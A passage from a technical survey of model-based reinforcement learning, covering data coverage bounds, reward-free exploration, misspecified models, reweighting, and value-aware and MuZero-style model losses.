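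For a table, this follows from applying the law of large numbers to each row separately. The share of times that $(s,a)$ led to $s'$ approaches $P(s' \mid s,a)$ whichever policy chose $a$. For a model with shared parameters, maximum likelihood minimises the average Kullback–Leibler divergence under $\mu$. The true model has zero divergence on every pair, and any model that differs from it on a sampled pair has a positive average. Changing the weights $\mu$ changes how much each error counts, but the true model's average stays at zero.

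Two owners' estimates of the chance that a service works can both converge to 0.5 but at very different speeds. A standard error of 0.05 requires 100 services. An owner who services the machine on one worn day in ten performs about 8 services in 100 days, so reaching 100 takes 1,250 days. An owner who services it on half of the worn days, on average, needs 450 days.

*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) describes how textbook methods in control engineering excite the system persistently, so that the data cover all its behaviour, and assume that the true system belongs to the model class. If no model in the class is exactly right, the data distribution $\mu$ determines which errors the best-fitting model makes. If the log omits information that the data-collection policy $\pi_b$ used to choose actions, the transition frequencies in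 the log can depend on $\pi_b$. If $\pi_b$ no longer tries a state-action pair, a longer log does not improve the estimate for that pair.

### A bound for one round of collection

With a finite log, the question is how much an uneven $\mu$ can cost. Ross and Bagnell answer it for an agent that collects data once, fits a model and plans on it. Their bound uses a coefficient for each policy:

$$c_\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

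This is the largest factor by which $\pi$ visits a pair more often than the data do. A low value means good coverage. Written for rewards instead of costs, the bound is that for any comparison policy $\pi'$,

$$J(\pi',P) - J(\hat\pi,P) \le \epsilon_{\text{plan}} + \frac{c_{\hat\pi}+c_{\pi'}}{2}\cdot\frac{\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot\epsilon_{\text{model}}.$$

The left side is what the agent loses by following its plan instead of $\pi'$. On the right, $\epsilon_{\text{plan}} = J(\pi',\hat P) - J(\hat\pi,\hat P)$ is the amount by which $\pi'$ beats the plan in the model, which is zero or less if the planner found the optimum. $R$ is the difference between the largest and smallest reward, and the fraction containing it converts errors in probabilities into errors in value. The last factor, $\epsilon_{\text{model}}$, is the model's average error under $\mu$, where the error on a pair is the sum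 of the absolute differences between true and estimated next-state probabilities.

The proof combines the simulation lemma with the split of the loss. By the lemma, the model's error about the value of $\pi$ depends on its average error under $d^\pi$. To replace $d^\pi$ by the data distribution, write $e(s,a)$ for the error on a pair and multiply and divide by $\mu$:

$$\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,e(s,a) = \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\,\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\,e(s,a) \le c_\pi \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,e(s,a).$$

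The loss involves the model's errors about two policies, $\pi'$ and $\hat\pi$, and so the bound contains two coefficients.

An agent cannot measure $\epsilon_{\text{model}}$ directly, because it observes single next states rather than their distribution. Ross and Bagnell therefore also state the bound using the average Kullback–Leibler divergence $\kappa$, which maximum likelihood minimises, since $\epsilon_{\text{model}}$ is at most $\sqrt{2\kappa}$. They divide the error into a part that shrinks as data accumulate and a part that remains because no model in the class fits better. In the base case the second part is zero, so the bound falls to zero with more data, provided the coefficients are finite and the planner finds the optimum.

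The bound can be very loose. For the owner who estimates from the log that only 20% of services work, $c$ is 1.79 for the planned policy and 3.77 for the best one, and the average error is 0.048. The bound on the loss is then about 119, although the actual loss is 13.9 and no policy can be worth more than 100. But Ross and Bagnell construct other examples in which the bound holds with equality.

Suppose that 1% of the data concern one pair, and that $\hat\pi$ spends half its time on it. Then $c_{\hat\pi}$ is at least $0.5/0.01 = 50$. Suppose also that the average error on the data is 0.01. If all of that error is on this pair, the error there is 1, so half of the predicted probability is in the wrong place. The average error under $\hat\pi$ is then at least $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. If the error is spread evenly over all pairs, the average under $\hat\pi$ is still 0.01. The average over held-out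 records is 0.01 in both cases, so it helps to report errors separately for rare pairs.

In a table, having one fiftieth as many records of the pair multiplies the typical sampling error by only $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7. With 100 of the 10,000 records concerning the pair, the estimate of a probability near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.05. Data gathered in the proportions of $\hat\pi$ would have included 5,000 such records and reduced the standard error to 0.007. A neural network's error on a rare pair is not limited by any such rule.

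Of the two coefficients, Ross and Bagnell call $c_{\pi'}$ inevitable, because no method can be expected to match a policy that spends most of its time where there is almost no data. If the best policy relies on servicing and the log contains almost no services, the owner lacks the evidence needed to choose that policy.

The coefficient $c_{\hat\pi}$ measures the mismatch between the collected data and the planned policy $\hat\pi$. It can be huge even if the data cover an excellent policy very well, because the planner may choose a different one. Nobody can know it when the data are collected, since $\hat\pi$ depends on the model, which depends on the data. The agent can only assume the largest $c_\pi$ among the policies it might end up with. Ross and Bagnell expect something close to this worst case in practice, because the model may badly underestimate costs where data are scarce, and the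 planner then chooses a policy that visits those regions.

The mirrored simulation lemma averages over a policy's occupancy in the estimated model, so the same bound holds with that occupancy in $c_{\hat\pi}$. The agent can compute this version of $c_{\hat\pi}$ once it has a plan. A high value is a warning that the plan relies on poorly known state-action pairs, though it comes too late to change how the data were collected.

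For a single round of collection, the safest $\mu$ is often uniform over all state-action pairs. No coefficient can then exceed $|S||A|$, but that number is enormous in a large problem, and sampling pairs uniformly usually requires a simulator. An agent can avoid the dependence on $c_{\hat\pi}$ by also collecting data with its planned policies, as in Ross and Bagnell's iterative method.

### Pairs with no data

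If $\hat\pi$ visits a pair that the data never contain, $c_{\hat\pi}$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. A better analysis of the same data cannot fix this. Suppose that an owner has never serviced a worn machine. The log looks the same whether services work half the time or never. Never servicing is worth 61.4 in both cases, while always servicing is worth 75.3 if services work half the time and 35.7 if they never work. Every fixed policy, including one that services at random, is worse than the best policy in at least one of these cases.

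Planning still returns an answer when the records contain no instance of servicing. The count ratio for servicing is then zero divided by zero, so the software fills in that row of the transition model using a default the programmer chose. If the default gives every next state the same probability, the estimated chance of success is 0.5 and the plan is to service. If the default is that an untried action changes nothing, the plan is never to service. A neural network has no blank rows, because it generalises from the state-action pairs in its training data. It may generalise correctly, but the records alone don't guarantee that.

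Sometimes an agent can collect data only with a base policy and cannot put the system into a state of its choosing. Ross and Bagnell note that a plan that leads into states the base policy never visits can then be arbitrarily worse than the base policy. Missing data can also prevent an agent from finding better behavior. Levine and colleagues observe that if no record leads to a high-reward region, it may be impossible to discover that region from the log.

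If no policy can reach a state-action pair, every policy's occupancy there is zero, so a gap in the data at that pair does no harm. The data therefore need to cover the pairs that some relevant policy would visit, but this does not determine which policies are relevant.

### Covering every policy or one good policy

All-policy coverage means that $c_\pi$ stays below a moderate limit for every policy. Single-policy coverage requires this only for one good policy, ideally $\pi^*$.

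With all-policy coverage, certainty equivalence is safe once there are enough data to make the average model error small. This coverage limits the mismatch between the data and whatever policy the planner returns, so the mismatch can do only limited damage. It also lets the model be reused with different rewards. Without it, a model that is accurate enough for today's rewards may fail when they change, because the new plan can visit state-action pairs that are missing from both the old plan and the data.

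Single-policy coverage is much easier to get. Expert demonstrations provide it, and if the expert is optimal, $c_{\pi^*}$ is about 1, its lowest possible value. But if the expert's policy is deterministic, a planner that treats the fitted model as true can choose an action for which there is no evidence.

The earlier example of the 21 routes shows how little single-policy coverage helps an ordinary planner. The log contains 180 trips, with 100 on the best route and four on each of the others, so $c$ is 1.8 for the policy that takes the best route and 45 for a policy that takes one of the others. The log covers the best policy very well, yet the planner chooses a bad route in more than 70% of cases.

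Single-policy coverage can be enough if the planner penalizes poorly covered state-action pairs, as pessimistic methods do. Without this penalty, the agent must either have data that cover everything the planner might choose or collect more data after planning.

Neither kind of coverage requires the data to contain a complete run of the good policy, because the coefficient compares shares of individual state-action pairs. If one record goes from A to B and another from B to C, a planner can join them into a route from A to C that appears in no record. Levine and colleagues give this as a reason to expect that a plan can be better than anything in the data set.

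### Exploring without a reward

An agent can deliberately collect data that achieves all-policy coverage. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) formulates this as a two-phase task. In the first phase, the agent explores for a number of episodes, each $H$ steps long, and sees states but no rewards. In the second, it is given a reward function with values between 0 and 1 at each step, and must find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best without collecting more data. The same data set must suffice for every such reward function, including one chosen to be difficult.

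Random actions are a poor way to explore. Suppose a passage is 10 steps long and each step offers four actions, of which one leads forward and the other three lead back to the start. An agent that acts at random gets through in ten steps about once in a million attempts, while a policy that always takes the forward action gets through every time. The coefficient for that policy is therefore very large at the end of the passage.

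The algorithm of Jin and colleagues takes each state and time step in turn and gives the agent an artificial reward of 1 for being in that state at that step. The best policy for this reward is the one most likely to be in that state at that step, and an existing reinforcement learning method finds it approximately. On arrival, the agent picks an action at random so that all actions get tried. Once it has learned a policy for every state and time step, the agent collects data by drawing one of these policies at random for each episode. It then estimates the transition model from the transition counts and plans on it as usual.

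Some states are hard to reach under any policy. If even the best policy for reaching a state gets there once in a million episodes, collecting enough data to estimate accurately what happens there is infeasible. It is also unnecessary, because such a rare state has little effect on any policy's expected return. The algorithm therefore ignores states that every policy reaches with probability below $\delta = \varepsilon/(2SH^2)$, where $S$ is the number of states. There are at most $SH$ combinations of state and step, and each can affect the return by at most $H$ when it occurs, so the ignored ones contribute at most $SH \cdot \delta \cdot H = \varepsilon/2$ in total.

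For all other states, Jin and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

$$\frac{\Pr^\pi_h(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)} \le 2SAH \quad \text{for every policy } \pi \text{ and action } a,$$

where $h$ is the time step and $A$ the number of actions. This is all-policy coverage, obtained without a simulator. The factor reflects the design: the agent aims at a particular target in one episode out of $SH$, takes a particular action there once in $A$ times, and reaches the target at least half as often as the best policy could. With enough data, the model's value for every policy under every reward is then within $\varepsilon$ of the true value.

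Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, show that a single policy can, in principle, provide similar coverage. Take the occupancy $\mu^*$ that maximises the sum of $\log \mu_h(s,a)$ over all pairs and steps. The logarithm falls steeply near zero, so neglecting any pair is expensive. At the maximum, a small move towards the occupancy $\mu^\pi$ of another policy cannot increase the sum. The derivative of the logarithm is $1/\mu^*$, which gives

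$$\sum_{s,a,h} \frac{\mu^\pi_h(s,a) - \mu^*_h(s,a)}{\mu^*_h(s,a)} \le 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_{s,a,h}\frac{\mu^\pi_h(s,a)}{\mu^*_h(s,a)} \le SAH.$$

Finding $\mu^*$ exactly would require the true transition model. Ridel and Cohen's algorithm approximates it while exploring, except for hard-to-reach states.

#### What it costs

Jin and colleagues prove that collecting enough data to plan well for every reward takes a number of episodes proportional to at least $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ when the reward is known from the start. The extra factor of $S$ arises because a reward given later can fall on exactly the states whose probabilities the model has wrong, so the agent needs the whole row to be accurate. With one known reward, inaccurate rows can still give a near-optimal plan, as in the simulator setting.

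The proof uses a state from which each action leads to one of many end states with nearly equal probabilities. Choosing the right action for every possible set of rewards on the end states takes a number of samples per action proportional to the number of end states. Jin and colleagues then place many such states at the ends of branching paths. The agent has to learn each of them separately, which adds a second factor of $S$ to the bound.

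Their own algorithm needs on the order of $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) drops the artificial targets and explores to reduce the error in the estimated value of any policy under any reward, which lowers the factor $H^5$ to $H^4$. Ménard and colleagues reduced it to $H^3$ in 2021. Ridel and Cohen have now proved that $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ is the best possible, up to logarithmic factors, when the transition probabilities may differ at each time step.

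An agent may not have to prepare for every reward. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) considers a limited number of rewards that are fixed in advance but hidden during exploration. In this setting, about $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough when $\varepsilon$ is small enough, which is as few as any method needs for a single known reward. Li, Yan and colleagues design their exploration policy for a pessimistic planner, as do Ridel and Cohen.

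The condition on $\varepsilon$ matters a lot because these bounds also contain a second term that grows more slowly as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The table gives both terms for 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Rewards served | Main term (episodes) | Second term (episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | any | $10^{11}$ | $2\times10^{16}$ |
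| Ménard and colleagues | any | $10^{9}$ | none listed |
| Li and colleagues | a limited number | $10^{7}$ | $1.3\times10^{17}$ |
| Ridel and Cohen | a limited number | $10^{7}$ | $2\times10^{9}$ |

In this example, preparing for fewer rewards reduces only the main term. The method of Ménard and colleagues covers every reward and still has the lowest total. For the method of Li and colleagues, the main term dominates only when $\varepsilon$ is below about $10^{-11}$. Ridel and Cohen raise that limit to 0.001, but most applications need far less accuracy than that. These are worst-case guarantees, and the methods may do better on ordinary problems.

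Even the best of these numbers, a billion episodes for a hundred states, rules out such methods for a robot with a camera. The number of episodes needed grows with the number of states, so it becomes manageable only if the environment has structure that the agent can use. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extends the two phases to environments described by $d$ features. The agent explores by rewarding itself for visiting state-action pairs it is uncertain about.

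*Optimal Horizon-Free Reward-Free Exploration for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2023) studies environments whose transition model is a weighted combination of $d$ known models, so only the weights must be learned. If the total reward of an episode is at most $H$, its algorithm needs about $d^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. With $d = 20$, $H = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, that is about a million episodes, regardless of the number of states. The guarantee holds only if the true transition model is one of these combinations.

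## When no model in the class is exactly right

If the model class contains the true transition model, all estimation policies lead to that model given enough data on every state-action pair. Model classes for real systems rarely contain the true model. For example, no network of manageable size exactly reproduces the friction and slack in a robot's joints. When the class is misspecified in this way, the estimation policy affects which model the agent learns, even with infinite data.

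### The best-fitting model depends on the data

As the log grows, maximum likelihood converges to the candidate with the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, averaged over the data distribution $\mu$:

$$\theta^*(\mu) = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\big].$$

When the class doesn't contain $P$, every model in it is wrong about some state-action pairs, and improving the fit on one pair can worsen it on another. The best-fitting model trades off these errors, weighting each pair by $\mu$. If a single policy $\pi_b$ collected the data, $\mu$ is the occupancy of that policy. The econometrician Halbert White set out the statistics of such estimates in 1982.

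A one-step example makes this concrete. An agent in state 0 chooses a number $u$, which takes it to state $u^2$. All its candidate models have the form $s' = \theta u$. If they predict a normal distribution with fixed variance, maximum likelihood minimises the average of $(u^2-\theta u)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\theta^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\mu[u^3]}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[u^2]}.$$

The task is to land on state 1, so the right action is $u=1$. An agent that trusts its model plans $u = 1/\theta$.

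| Actions in the data | Best-fitting $\theta$ | Planned action | Predicted landing | Actual landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| near 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.44 |
| half near 0.5, half near 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.51 |
| spread evenly from 0 to 2 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.44 |

Every model predicts that its plan will hit the target exactly, but the first plan overshoots by a wide margin and the others fall short. A million more records near 0.5 would leave the first estimate at 0.5 and only make the agent more certain of it. Held-out records from the same log wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the model's predictions are off by less than 0.03 for actions between 0.45 and 0.55.

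The last row is perhaps the most surprising, because the plan misses the correct action even though the data cover every action from 0 to 2 equally well. With a tabular model, that coverage would have been enough for a good plan. Here, large actions dominate the fit because they produce large squared errors. The resulting error belongs to the part of Ross and Bagnell's bound that a longer log does not remove.

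Adding a $u^2$ term to the models would solve the problem, but for a real robot nobody knows which term is missing. Within the given class, the agent would do best with $\theta=1$, which it would get from data near $u=1$, the action it is trying to find.

### Weighting the records toward the plan

An agent can change the terms of the compromise without collecting anything new. It multiplies the prediction error on each record by an importance weight,

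$$w(s,a) = \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy for which it needs the model. The weighted average over $\mu$ equals the plain average over $d^\pi$, so the fit converges to the best-fitting model for $\pi$'s occupancy. In a table with every entry free, the weights change nothing.

Weighting the records increases the variance of the fit. In the earlier log of 10,000 records, 1% concern a pair where the plan spends half its time. If the plan's remaining time follows the proportions of the data, the 100 records of that pair each get a weight of 50, and the others get about 0.5. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, is then about 396, so the weighted fit is roughly as noisy as one from 396 records drawn in the plan's proportions. If the model class is correct after all, the weighting adds this noise without any benefit. Weighting also can't make up for a pair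 having no records.

The weights also require a policy, which comes from the model. Agents that train on rollouts handle this by refitting the model for their current policy as it changes, but each new fit can change the policy again.

*Live in the Moment* (Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the problem arises in practice. The experiments used a four-layer network as the model in MBPO, Janner and colleagues' method for training a policy on short rollouts from recorded states. On simulated robots, the model's error was low when averaged over data from all past policies, but clearly higher on new data from the current policy. Training the model to convergence on the full log barely reduced its error on the new data.

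Wang and colleagues' bound on the gap between predicted and actual return suggests giving all the weight to the past policy closest to the current one. But each policy acts for only a few steps before the next one replaces it, so its records alone are too few for an accurate model. They therefore weight each past policy by the inverse of its distance from the current policy, measured by how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and give the current policy the largest weight. They also tried a much simpler scheme in which a record's weight falls with its age.

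| Simulated robot | Equal weights | Weights by age, best of four decay rates | Weights by distance between policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,126 | 3,383 | 3,641 |
| Walker2d | 4,366 | 4,643 | 5,304 |
| Humanoid | 4,148 | 5,198 | 5,885 |

Both schemes raise the return on all three robots. Weighting by age alone, which favours recent data, achieves between 30% and 60% of the gain. Wang and colleagues warn that a model fitted so closely to the current policy may generalise poorly, which would hurt performance in tasks that need a lot of exploration.

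*Transition Occupancy Matching*, a method by Ma, Sivakumar and colleagues (2023), weights individual transitions. It trains a classifier to distinguish the current policy's transitions from the rest of the log, then uses the classifier's output to estimate how relevant each transition is to the policy, including to its later behavior. Another term limits variance by keeping the weighted data close to the whole log. The method then fits the model by weighted maximum likelihood.

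Their simplest test is close to the $u^2$ example. A car has to drive along a road through rocky ground using a linear model, which describes the road well but can't describe the rocks, where steering has a different effect at each spot. Most of the log comes from random driving over the whole map, and the rest is a few expert drives that stay on the road. The unweighted model is fitted to the rocks too and produces poor plans, while the weighted model fits the road and produces much better ones. The test favors the weighted model, though, because Ma and colleagues gave their method one of the expert drives as the policy to fit. An agent without an expert would have to learn that the road matters.

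The method had to use its own current policy on the five simulated robots, and it did best on four of them. On the humanoid, its return was at least 60% higher than that of MBPO with equal weights. Ma and colleagues also implemented an earlier version of Wang and colleagues' method, using weights that decay with a record's age, and it did worse in the end. Their own method often gave older records higher weights than newer ones, so age is only a rough guide to relevance. They ran four seeds per robot and plotted the best return reached so far, so the plots would not show any later collapse.

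### Accurate predictions and poor plans

Reweighting changes where the model is accurate, but it still relies on the assumption that better prediction in the right place means better planning. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* and found it unreliable. They use the term "objective mismatch" for training a model to predict and then using it to earn reward, in the hope that better predictions will bring more reward.

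In one study, researchers trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 models of a running robot called the half-cheetah. For each model, they compared the likelihood it assigned to a data set with the reward a planner earned using it. On data from expert runs, higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward. This relation weakened as the data covered more of the state space, and they found no clear trend on data representing the whole space. During the training of individual cart models, reward peaked and then declined, while validation error was still slowly improving after 500 passes through the data.

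Another experiment by Lambert and colleagues shows that, for at least one model, errors in places the planner never goes can't be the whole explanation for the missing trend on data from the whole space. They took a cart model with which the planner earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood on data from the planner's own runs. The reward fell to 98 and the likelihood rose slightly. The planned actions were nearly the same as before, except for a change around one moment that affected the outcome of the whole run. So a model can be accurate on average over the right distribution and still be wrong about a step that matters. Because an optimiser searched for this model, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one like it.

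Lambert and colleagues also tried reweighting the training data, giving less weight to points farther from an expert's trajectory. This helped when data were scarce. Models trained only on points very close to the trajectory did worse, because the controller strays into states where the model has no training data. They note that the method also needs the expert's trajectory in advance.

Vemula, Song and colleagues (2023), in *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL*, give a small example in which minimizing prediction error selects the worse model for planning. The cost is tiny in every state except B, where it is 1, and only the agent's action in state A is critical. The model class contains one model that predicts transitions correctly only at A and another that predicts them correctly everywhere except A. The second has the lower prediction error, but the first gives the better plan.

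### Losses that measure errors in value

By the simulation lemma, what matters for a policy's value is $\Delta$, the error in the expected value of the next state. Farahmand and colleagues turned this into a loss in 2017, called value-aware model learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as the worst error in expected next-state value over a class $\mathcal V$ of value functions, averaged over the data:

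$$L_{\mathrm{VA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\left[\sup_{V\in\mathcal V}\Big|\sum_{s'}\big(P(s' \mid s,a)-P_\theta(s' \mid s,a)\big)V(s')\Big|^2\right].$$

The class $\mathcal V$ is needed because the agent doesn't yet know the right value function. An iterative version from 2018 replaces the class with the agent's current value estimate. In Vemula and colleagues' example, minimizing the value-aware loss selects the right model, because a mistake about A produces a value error of almost 1, while the other mistakes confuse states with nearly the same value.

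The choice of $\mathcal V$ determines which model errors the loss penalizes. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out the case in which $\mathcal V$ contains every function that changes by at most $C$ per unit of distance between states. The worst squared error is then $C^2W_1^2$, where $W_1$, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn the predicted distribution into the true one. Because this class is so broad, the loss penalizes every kind of displacement in the state space. A smaller class leaves more errors unpenalized, but it is also more likely to omit the value function the planner ends up using.

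When states are images, the main advantage is the ability to ignore detail. A network trained to reproduce pixels uses capacity to model leaves moving in the background, which don't affect the reward. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) separates errors by state dimension and reports that noise in irrelevant dimensions doesn't change behaviour compared with a perfect model.

But the average in $L_{\mathrm{VA}}$ is still over $\mu$, so the fitted model still depends on the estimation policy. In the $u^2$ example, suppose the loss uses $-(s'-1)^2$ as the value of landing on $s'$. If all the data are at $u=0.5$, the loss is zero at the old estimate, $\theta=0.5$, which leads to the old plan of $u=2$. It is also zero at $\theta=3.5$. That model predicts a landing on 1.75 instead of 0.25, but both are 0.75 away from the target of 1 and so have the same value. Planning with it gives $u=0.29$ and a landing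 on 0.08, which also misses the target.

With data spread evenly from 0 to 2, minimising the value-aware loss gives $\theta \approx 1.75$. The agent then plans $u=0.57$ and lands on 0.33, which is worse than the 0.44 it reaches with the ordinary squared error. Actions near 2 land near 4, where the value is about $-9$, and minimising the loss mostly means fitting these very low values, even though no sensible plan would use such actions. Values that are accurate on average over the data therefore don't guarantee an accurate comparison between the few actions that might be best.

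### Which policies the model has to be right for

Value equivalence replaces the average with an explicit requirement. A model is value equivalent to the environment for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$ if, for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every $v$ in $\mathcal V$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s' \mid s,a)v(s')\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)v(s')\Big] \quad \text{in every state } s.$$

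This condition means that one step of value calculation gives the same result in the model as in the environment. Grimm and colleagues introduced the principle in 2020. If $\Pi$ contains all policies and $\mathcal V$ all functions, only the true model satisfies the condition, so the agent must again model the whole environment.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, loosen the requirement by considering only the functions that are values of some policy. A model is proper value equivalent for $\Pi$ if

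$$\hat V^\pi = V^\pi \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi.$$

Suppose the owner's machine has a lamp that flickers and affects nothing. The original definition, with all functions included, requires the model to predict the lamp, because one of the functions is 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. The proper form allows any prediction about the lamp, since no policy's value depends on the lamp.

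If $\Pi$ contains every deterministic policy, a policy that is optimal for the model is also optimal in the environment. This is because the model gives every deterministic policy its true value, and so ranks them correctly, and at least one of them is optimal in the environment. The model may still give the wrong value for policies that randomise. Grimm and colleagues construct a three-state example in which every deterministic policy has the right value and a random one does not. Since $\pi_b$ usually randomises, planning on a model can produce an optimal policy even if the model gives the wrong value for the policy that collected its data.

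Grimm and colleagues note that omitting even one policy from $\Pi$ can make the plan suboptimal, if that policy is the only optimal one and the model underestimates its value. The owner with the estimate of 0.2 loses 13.9 in this way, because the model is right about never servicing but underestimates the value of always servicing.

The opposite mistake can cause a larger loss. Suppose services never work in reality but always work in the model. The model is still exactly right about never servicing, which is now the best policy. But its predicted value for always servicing is 84.7, so the planner chooses that policy and gets 35.7, a loss of 25.7. The planner chooses the missing policy because its predicted value is too high, and nothing ties that prediction to the true value.

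If the planner considers only policies in $\Pi$, it loses at most the difference in value between the best policy in $\Pi$ and the best policy overall. If it searches more widely, the loss can be as large as the model's errors about policies outside $\Pi$. In either case the planner needs to know what $\Pi$ is. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) proposes that anyone who claims a world model is accurate should declare the policies, value functions and outcomes for which the claim holds.

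The estimation policy matters here because enforcing value equivalence for a policy requires an estimate of that policy's true value, which the agent can only get from data that cover the policy. It is easy to make a model right for $\pi_b$ and similar policies, but planning tends to move outside the set of policies the data cover. There are also $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic policies, far too many to check one by one.

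A value-equivalent model is also specific to the reward it was built for. If the owner later gets paid for running the machine while the lamp is on, a model that ignored the lamp can't be used to plan for the new reward, even if the log recorded the lamp every day.

### When the value loss prefers a wrong model

MuZero's training loss compares predicted rewards and values with recorded ones. Grimm and colleagues argue that, under mild assumptions, minimising this loss also reduces the error in proper value equivalence. How accurate a trained MuZero model is for policies that didn't generate its training data is still an empirical question, and there are also doubts about the loss itself.

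Jiang constructs a case in which the true transition model doesn't minimise a simplified version of the MuZero loss, even with unlimited data. This loss replays the recorded actions in the model and squares the difference between predicted and recorded rewards. In Jiang's case, the first step leads to state A or state C with equal probability. In A, going left earns 1 and going right earns nothing, while in C the rewards are reversed. In a third state, B, either action earns ½, but the agent never reaches B.

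Under the true model, the simulated state is A or C at random, whatever the recorded state was. The predicted reward is off by 1 in half of the cases, so the average squared loss is ½. A model that always moves to B predicts a reward of ½, which is always off by ½, so its average squared loss is ¼. Training therefore selects the wrong model. Under that model, the best policy, which goes left in A and right in C, has a value of ½ instead of 1.

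Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, trace this kind of failure to a variance term. If the agent draws one next state $\hat s'$ from its model and compares its value with that of the recorded next state $s'$, the average squared difference is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V(\hat s')-V(s'))^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[V(\hat s')]-\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(V(\hat s')\big) + \mathrm{Var}\big(V(s')\big).$$

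The first term is the error the agent is meant to remove. The last term is the same for every model. But the agent can also lower the loss by making the model less random than the environment, which reduces the middle term.

The machine owner's log shows how bad this can be. Four of ten services worked. Let $q$ be the model's probability that a service works, and keep the values of a good and a worn machine fixed. The loss is then proportional to the chance that the simulated result differs from the recorded one:

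$$0.4(1-q) + 0.6q = 0.4 + 0.2q.$$

This is lowest at $q=0$, so the agent concludes that services never work, plans never to service the machine and loses 13.9. Maximum likelihood on the same ten records estimates $q=0.4$, which leads to the best plan. The model class is not misspecified in the usual sense, since it contains the right answer.

Voelcker and colleagues propose subtracting the variance of the model's own values from the loss. The agent can estimate this variance from two or more samples, because it can draw from its model any number of times. In the example, subtracting $q(1-q)$ leaves $0.4-0.8q+q^2$, which is lowest at $q=0.4$. The correction repairs the training of the model, but it only partly repairs MuZero's practice of training the value function with the same loss, because matching an average over next states doesn't determine the value of each one. Voelcker and colleagues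 recommend learning the values separately.

Another solution is to use a deterministic model, which makes the middle term zero. Such a model can't represent random transitions, but Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under continuity conditions, for any given value function there is a deterministic one-step model with the correct expected values. If the next state is worth 0 or 100 with equal probability, the model can predict a state worth 50.

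Jiang's other counterexample applies to deterministic environments and bears directly on the estimation policy. The agent goes left or right at each of $H$ steps. In the true environment, it earns 1 if its last action is left and nothing otherwise. A wrong model is identical except that it gives a total reward of 100 if the agent goes right at every step. Since the loss depends only on rewards, the two models differ on a single sequence of actions. An estimation policy that acts at random produces that sequence with probability $(1/2)^H$, about once in a million runs for $H=20$. Until that sequence appears in the data, both models have the same loss, and a planner using the wrong one goes right at every step and earns nothing instead of the predicted 100.

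Yet every state-action pair that matters is well covered in this log, with a coefficient of at most 2. Maximum likelihood would quickly reject the wrong model because it compares next states. With the reward-prediction loss, the agent needs data that cover whole sequences of actions. Jiang concedes that one could instead blame the definition of coverage, because most of the wrong model's states never appear in the data. Either way, a loss that ignores the states discards some of the evidence in the log.

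### What the experiments support

Value-aware losses have had mixed results. Ma and colleagues tested VaGraM, which weights the prediction error in each state dimension by how strongly the value depends on it. One version struggled on four of five robots and learned nothing useful on the humanoid, and another failed on the hopper, one of the simplest robots. Ma and colleagues suspect that the method is sensitive to the type of model. They also point out that value estimates mean little early in training, particularly when rewards are rare, so a loss built on them can't guide the model at that stage. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) found that both the value-aware loss and the reweighting by Lambert and colleagues did poorly on a task in which a robotic claw turns a screw.

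Voelcker and colleagues dispute earlier reports that the iterative value-aware loss is unstable. Those earlier experiments hadn't used current network designs or the additional losses that now usually accompany them. When Voelcker and colleagues tested the loss, it was stable and performed at least as well as MuZero's on simulated humanoid and dog robots. Correcting the MuZero-style loss for the variance clearly helped on the humanoid and made less difference elsewhere.

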